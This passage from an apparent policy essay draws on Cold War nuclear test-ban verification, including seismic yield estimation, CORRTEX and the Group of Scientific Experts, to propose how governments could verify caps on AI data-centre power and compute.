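The head of the US arms control agency recommended limiting nuclear tests to 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could easily have monitored all three limits, so van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose 150 mostly because it would hardly affect American weapons.

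The limit also didn't take effect until the end of March 1976. In the meantime the United States tested designs two to seven times larger than the limit, and it assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. A data center freeze that gave companies two years' notice would probably cause a similar rush.

#### Estimating the size of an explosion

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, and analysts estimate its yield from their strength:

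> seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + a correction for the test site

American analysts worked out A and B largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The US government had known about this problem since the 1960s. When it applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it got an estimate of 300 kilotons.

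In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the 150-kiloton limit, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. The Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested. This made them less likely to miss a violation but more likely to report a false one. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still come out above the limit, but no more than random error would produce if none had exceeded it.

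Even with a correct formula, the official uncertainty was a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 could therefore have been as large as 300, but a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. A cheater also couldn't rely on the error to hide a violation, since a 200-kiloton test might be measured at 250.

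Combining independent kinds of seismic wave would have helped. If each of *n* methods is accurate to within a factor *K*, together they are accurate to within:

> K^(1/√n)

Combining two methods reduces a factor-of-two uncertainty to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. This works for random errors but not for a bias that all the methods share. Power estimates in an AI agreement could have such a bias. Epoch AI was able to check its cooling model against a known capacity at only two sites, so if Chinese operators run their equipment differently, the model might be wrong in the same direction across China.

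The 1974 treaty already contained a remedy for the bias. Each country was to give the other the true yields of some past tests, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But this exchange depended on ratification, and the United States didn't ratify. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988.

#### The joint experiment

The Reagan administration wanted new rules based on measurements at the test site. In its preferred method, called CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The cable must be placed precisely, because at around 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

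In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats settle the argument (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). They planned one explosion at each country's test site, and both sides would measure each one. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. President Reagan said that day that the aim was to make it easier to agree on effective verification (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed in Kazakhstan in September.

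The Nevada result embarrassed Washington. CORRTEX, the method American officials favoured, reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The officials said the test had been under the limit, and they were probably right. If so, the CORRTEX reading was an ordinary measurement error of the kind they had been treating as evidence against Moscow.

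The experiment still led to a new protocol, which provided for seismic and on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. It entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it and seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

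### The Group of Scientific Experts

A slower, less famous project did more to prepare for a full test ban. After an expert meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group to make at least partial progress while governments disagreed about verification, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in July 1976, with scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

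Console (2025), an Italian member of the group, describes its work in *The GSE Story*. The scientists designed a worldwide network of seismic stations that would send data to shared centers, and tested it three times. In 1984 the stations exchanged brief measurements, mainly over the weather services' communication system. In 1991 they also sent full recordings to experimental centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. The last test began in 1995, involved more than 50 countries and ran until the treaty's own system took over in 2000.

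They could do all this without a treaty because there were plenty of earthquakes to measure. AI researchers could similarly test verification methods on ordinary commercial computing before any government agrees to limit it.

The preparation probably saved time once governments wanted a treaty. Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators had to take the group's work into account. President Clinton signed the finished treaty on 24 September 1996.

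The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is still not in force, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted on the 30th anniversary. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing. Its monitoring stations are running, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

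*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which both deny. Nobody can use the treaty to send inspectors to check. Thirty years after signature, the test ban has outside monitoring but no inspectors, although the experts designed their part of the system well and most of the world has ratified the treaty.

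### When a partial agreement gets in the way

Critics of partial agreements can point to the 33 years between the 1963 test ban and the signing of the complete ban. They can also cite the 150-kiloton treaty, which President Carter withdrew from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would use the debate to attach conditions that made one impossible. The Reagan and Bush administrations later insisted on ratifying the treaty, with better verification, before any further limits.

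Van der Vink and Paine argue that this was a delaying tactic. CORRTEX needs a cable beside the bomb, so it can measure only tests that the host has announced and would have been useless for detecting secret tests under a full ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the more time the two sides spent on methods irrelevant to a full ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. The White House also rejected a proposal for a dozen seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

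Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in this dispute. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine for an environmental group that had put its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986. But evidence from the other side supports them, both in Gaffney's account and in remarks that White House officials made privately to *Scientific American*.

Van der Vink and Paine's evidence shows that officials used the partial treaty to resist a full ban, but not that there would have been a full ban without it. They say the main obstacle was that several American administrations were unwilling to stop testing. An administration that wanted to keep testing could have found other excuses. Later presidents have had the monitoring network and still haven't secured ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but ultimately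 didn't, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

A government that didn't want inspectors could use the same tactic with a first AI agreement, by insisting on measuring megawatts more accurately before discussing anything else. Better measurements would improve a power cap but add almost nothing to an agreement on what the chips may compute.

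### Back to satellites

Governments can also give up inspections they already have. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it. New START expired in February 2026, and by April nothing had replaced it.

Morić and Korda's proposal, which the Federation of American Scientists published shortly before the expiry, would return to 1970s methods with much better satellites and the cooperative measures described earlier. Washington and Moscow would keep New START's limits on launchers and warheads. Morić and Korda would accept an informal arrangement if a treaty proved too hard, noting that both countries observed SALT II for years without ratifying it. Without those limits, they warn, each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles, perhaps doubling its deployed force within a few years.

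They hope this would leave a path back to fuller arms control. It is a sensible fallback, but it gives no reason to expect that inspections will follow. Inspections began when relations between Washington and Moscow improved and stopped when relations worsened. An agreement verified by satellite may be what two governments can manage when they trust each other very little, whether or not they have had inspectors before.

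### Clauses that could lead to a second agreement

#### Expiry dates

A fixed end date puts pressure on governments to replace an agreement only if they would dislike what happens when it lapses. SALT I's five-year limit ran out in October 1977, and its successor, which came in 1979, still had no inspectors. New START reached its final expiry date without a successor.

The treaty on peaceful explosions used a gentler rule. It ran for five years and then renewed automatically for five more unless either side gave six months' notice. Under this rule, a leader has to choose to end the agreement and defend that choice, but a weak agreement can also continue for decades without anyone improving it.

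#### Scheduled reviews

A review gives officials a deadline without ending the limits. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the chair of the test ban talks tried to finish before a spring 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He missed that deadline by more than a year, but it still mattered because states without nuclear weapons could withhold support for the extension if the nuclear powers showed no progress. A review of an AI agreement would need similar leverage, perhaps from countries that supply chipmaking equipment or host foreign data centers. It would achieve little if the only participants were two governments content with the existing terms.

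#### Automatic tightening

SALT II would have lowered the limit on missiles and bombers from 2,400 to 2,250 by the end of 1981, a cut of 6%. A 1992 American law was much stronger. It allowed at most 15 more nuclear tests and banned all testing after 31 December 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests three months before that deadline. The law wasn't the only reason for the treaty, since Russia and France had already paused their tests, but it meant American officials could no longer keep testing by letting the talks drag on.

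An AI limit would have to tighten just to stay where it was. Computing per megawatt rises by about a third a year, and on past trends training needs two-thirds less computing each year. A 500 MW cap would have to fall this fast to compensate:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To offset better chips | 500 MW | 375 MW | 281 MW | 211 MW |
| To offset better chips and algorithms | 500 MW | 125 MW | 31 MW | 8 MW |

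After three years, the cap in the bottom row would be below 10 MW, the size at which public methods begin to miss data centers. A cap that is lowered to keep up with technology would therefore soon stop being verifiable by satellite. Negotiators could treat three years as a rough deadline for getting inspectors, or stop lowering the cap and accept that it would restrain AI less each year.

#### Joint technical work

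Joint experiments are probably the easiest of these devices to accept, because they limit nothing. Chinese and Western researchers have already written together for the Safe AI Forum about verification. Next, each government could open one commercial data center to the other's engineers, who would measure its power use and compare it with satellite estimates. This would correct shared errors like the one that spoiled the American estimates of Soviet tests. To avoid the CORRTEX problem, the engineers should also test methods that only a later agreement would need, such as checking whether a group of chips is training a model.

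Three paragraphs could add these devices to the model article for a 500 MW cap:

> 8. This Article applies for three years, then renews yearly unless a Party gives six months' notice to end it.
> 9. For places not listed in Annex B, the limit falls to 375 MW after one year, 280 MW after two and 210 MW after three. It stops falling once each Party admits the other's inspectors to the gates of its listed data centers.
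> 10. Within six months of signature, each Party shall let the other's engineers into one commercial data center to measure its power and cooling. They shall also test methods of checking what its chips compute.

Paragraph 9 would give companies that want to build a reason to lobby for inspectors. They might lobby for leaving the agreement instead, so the clause would work only if leaving had serious consequences. China might also object, because Annex B protects existing giant sites, most of which are American. Paragraph 10 takes effect at signature because a ratification dispute delayed the calibration data for the 1974 treaty by 14 years.

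### How much time there is

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Governments would need special monitoring hardware in the data centers and a facility that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that AI can easily be trained across many small sites and that algorithms will improve rapidly, so governments might be able to verify simpler rules sooner.

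Five years is quick by nuclear standards. The group of seismologists worked for 20 years before it had a treaty to support. But most of the delay in the nuclear cases was political. Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency in January 1988, and its teams were at work in the Soviet Union by July. They needed scales, measuring tools and people who spoke Russian. To check computations without learning secrets, AI inspectors would need equipment that is still being developed, so political will alone wouldn't get them started in six months.

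AI would also change a great deal in five years. By the rough estimate given earlier, effective computing capacity would triple each year even under the strictest freeze, growing about 240-fold over five years, or about 1,000-fold if companies could replace their chips. Governments that waited for a first agreement before paying for the research would start it several years too late. If they needed to check computing before the hardware was ready, they would have to rely on people reading logs and questioning staff inside the laboratories, as Choussat and Khoja propose. They would then have to accept the exposure that a satellite agreement was meant to avoid.
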